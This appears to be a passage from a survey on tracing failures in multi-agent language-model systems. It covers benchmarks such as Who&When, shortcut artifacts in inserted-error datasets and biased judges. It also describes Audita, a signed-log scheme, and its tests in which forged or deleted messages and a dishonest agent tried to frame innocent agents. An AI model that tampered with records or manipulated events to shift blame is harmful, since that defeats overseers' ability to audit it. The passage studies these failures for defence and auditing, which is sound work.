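Pooling flags across jobs can reveal a change that is hard to see in any one job. Suppose each of the three jobs produces 1,000 documents a month, and staff normally flag 10 per job but flag 15 per job this month. Each job's count is 1.6 standard deviations above normal, which is unremarkable, but the pooled count is 45 instead of 30, or 2.8 standard deviations above normal. Pooling can also hide a fault. If one job's flags double to 20 and the others stay at 10, that job is 3.2 standard deviations above normal,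 but the pooled count is only 1.8 above. A hospital therefore needs to check both the pooled count and the count for each job.

Kellogg and colleagues present a proposal and report no trial. They acknowledge that nobody has a complete list of capabilities and that people can't check all the measures by hand. Hospitals would have to use other language models for much of the checking, and those models would need monitoring too.

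### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

Conventional software often stops with an error message where it fails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can instead make a bad decision and carry on, and the consequences may become visible only many steps later. This problem is worse when several agents pass work to one another.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced a benchmark called Who&When to measure how well language models find the responsible agent and step. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts labelled each log with the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. If $\tau^{(t)}$ is the run with the mistake at step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to match, and $Z$ is 1 for failure and 0 for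 success, the decisive step is

$$t^*=\min\{\,t : Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\,\}.$$

The experts judged this by reading the logs, without rerunning the tasks. They took 84 hours in total, nearly half an hour per log, and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

Having a model read the whole log at once worked best for naming the right agent, and succeeded in 53.5% of cases. The best method for finding the right step was to have a model go through the log step by step, but it succeeded in only 14.2% of cases. That is hardly better than guessing, which would be right 11.6% of the time, averaged the same way.

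Later methods first work out which steps used the results of which others. In an example from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), agents had to count the films that two box-office rankings had in common. One agent correctly retrieved a ranking at step 12. At step 16, another agent left out the film in tenth place and included the one in eleventh, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. By following the ranking from step to step, the method correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error. The method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also looks for loops in which agents repeat an attempt without making progress.

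| Results on Who&When | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Best original methods, May 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues, October 2026 | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| Deng and colleagues, October 2026 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The rows aren't exactly comparable, because the 2025 figures weight two sets of logs equally despite their different sizes, while the later figures weight each log equally. Newer models account for part of the progress. When Deng and colleagues reran one of the original methods, which repeatedly halves the log, it found the right step in up to 37.5% of cases. Long logs are still difficult. On the 58 logs from a carefully built system, some with more than 100 steps, Liao and colleagues found the right step only 32.8% of the time.

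Scores are higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, where Deng and colleagues correctly identified the faulty step in 80.3% of 300 text logs. The benchmark's 12,326 failures are artificial. According to *ReCast* (2026), the developers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the task then failed. This method gives the labels a firmer causal basis than expert opinion does, but inserting an error can leave traces that make it easy to find.

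*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports that in one agent system from a failure-attribution benchmark, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the inserted error. Picking the last step with reasoning therefore located the error 99.7% of the time. Models fine-tuned on this system's error labels scored at least 99.7%, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps, the fine-tuned models lost between 31 and 99 points, while the general models they tested lost at most 9.

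Another benchmark includes both inserted and natural errors. A simple program that looked at the words of one step at a time found 65.7% of the inserted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%, respectively. An organisation that wants to use such a tool should therefore test it on its own real failures.

### Using automated attribution to rank leads

Even the best-performing method on Who&When would identify the wrong agent more than one time in four. But Zhang and colleagues found that their early methods were more useful for a collection of failures than for a single one. On the logs from the carefully built system, all three methods correctly identified the agent with the most decisive errors, and two of the three got the top two right.

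Whether this works depends on what kind of mistakes a judge makes when it attributes failures to agents. Suppose three agents, a searcher, an analyst and a writer, work in that order, and 100 of their tasks fail. Judge A identifies the right agent half the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other two. Judge B correctly attributes all of the writer's errors and half of the other agents' errors, but it attributes the rest to the writer because the failure becomes visible in the final text.

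| Agent | Failures it caused | Blamed by judge A | Blamed by judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| Analyst | 24 | 31 | 12 |
| Writer | 16 | 29 | 58 |

Judge B's attributions are right 58% of the time and judge A's only 50%, but judge A produces the correct ranking, while judge B's ranking would point engineers to the wrong agent. More logs wouldn't correct judge B's bias. Staff can detect this kind of bias by checking a random sample of the attributions by hand.

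Acting on a ranking takes little effort, because engineers can test the top suspect before they change anything. There is some evidence that imperfect diagnoses help. Deng and colleagues gave theirs to a system that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for agents. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the system worked without the diagnoses.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends that a person remain responsible for any attribution with serious consequences. Suppose a coding agent makes a bad plan, edits the wrong module, runs a test in the wrong folder and misreads the result. A reviewer who counts these as four separate errors will miss that the plan led to the other three. To test for such a link, Jarmak asks whether the later failure could still have happened in the same way if the earlier step had been correct.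 If the log doesn't settle this, the reviewer should leave the cause open. Jarmak admits the evidence for this procedure is thin.

Some failures have no single correct explanation. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a benchmark that allows several perspectives on the same failure, and *RecordRoute* (2026) mentions a method that returns a range of suspicious steps instead of one.

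### Certified records and graded responsibility

After an accident in a factory run by AI agents, an insurer or a court may need more than a list of leads. The companies involved would also have reasons to dispute the log, or to alter it. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a system for this situation. It works as follows:

1. Each agent signs its messages with a secret key, lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and states the effect it intends.
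2. A recorder seals the messages at regular intervals, so that anyone can detect a later change or deletion.
3. After an accident, the software sets aside commands that never took effect. It gives the remaining causes a degree of responsibility, which can be shared, and it counts omissions such as a stop signal that nobody sent.
4. It reruns the events without each suspected cause to check that the harm becomes less likely.
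5. It reports separately what each agent's duties were, whether the agent broke them, whether that contributed to the accident, and how much harm resulted.

Keeping duty and cause separate addresses a weakness of Who&When. Du and Chen report that in 58.7% of its logs, an agent with a duty to check or coordinate the work stayed silent during the decisive error, but the label is for a different agent.

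The first test of Audita used agents that solved school mathematics problems together, with deliberately inserted faults. The error, measured as the total difference between the reported and true degrees of responsibility, averaged 0.589 for a language model acting as judge, 0.223 for Shapley values and 0.159 for Audita. The comparison favours Audita, because the true degrees follow the same definition of responsibility that it uses. Under that definition, at least 95% of the failures had two responsible agents, so a judge that names only one was bound to do badly.

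The tests on simulated robot accidents are more informative. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita never blamed anyone. The language-model judges named a culprit every time, even though their instructions allowed the answer "none". An organisation that asks a language model who caused a failure should expect it to name someone even when nobody is at fault.

Du and Chen also tampered with the records. Forged messages failed the signature check and did not change Audita's verdict, but in an unsigned copy of the same log they framed an innocent agent in all 450 attempts. When the researchers deleted messages, Audita reported a wider range of possible responsibility, which always included the true value. In another 600 simulated incidents, a dishonest agent with a valid key arranged events so that an innocent agent became a cause of the harm. Audita reported the innocent agent as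 a cause but never as culpable, because it had broken no duty.

That protection makes the list of duties very important. When the researchers changed only the standard of duty, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. Whoever writes the duties therefore has a large influence on who gets blamed, and a signature cannot show whether those duties are fair.

Audita also needs conditions that many organisations can't provide. It assumes that nobody steals a key, that agents influence one another only through recorded messages, and that the whole system can be rerun exactly. The last condition usually fails when a supplier hosts the model, and reruns then give only statistical evidence. On the Who&When logs, which can't be rerun, a reduced version identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases, slightly below the three ordinary judges it was compared with. All the evidence so far comes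 from simulations and test problems, not from working factories.

The method also requires a definite event, such as a collision or a spoiled batch. Du and Chen exclude harm that builds up gradually without crossing a threshold. No single mention of a goblin was a breach of duty, so even with a certified record of each answer, the mentions would still have had to be counted to reveal the habit.
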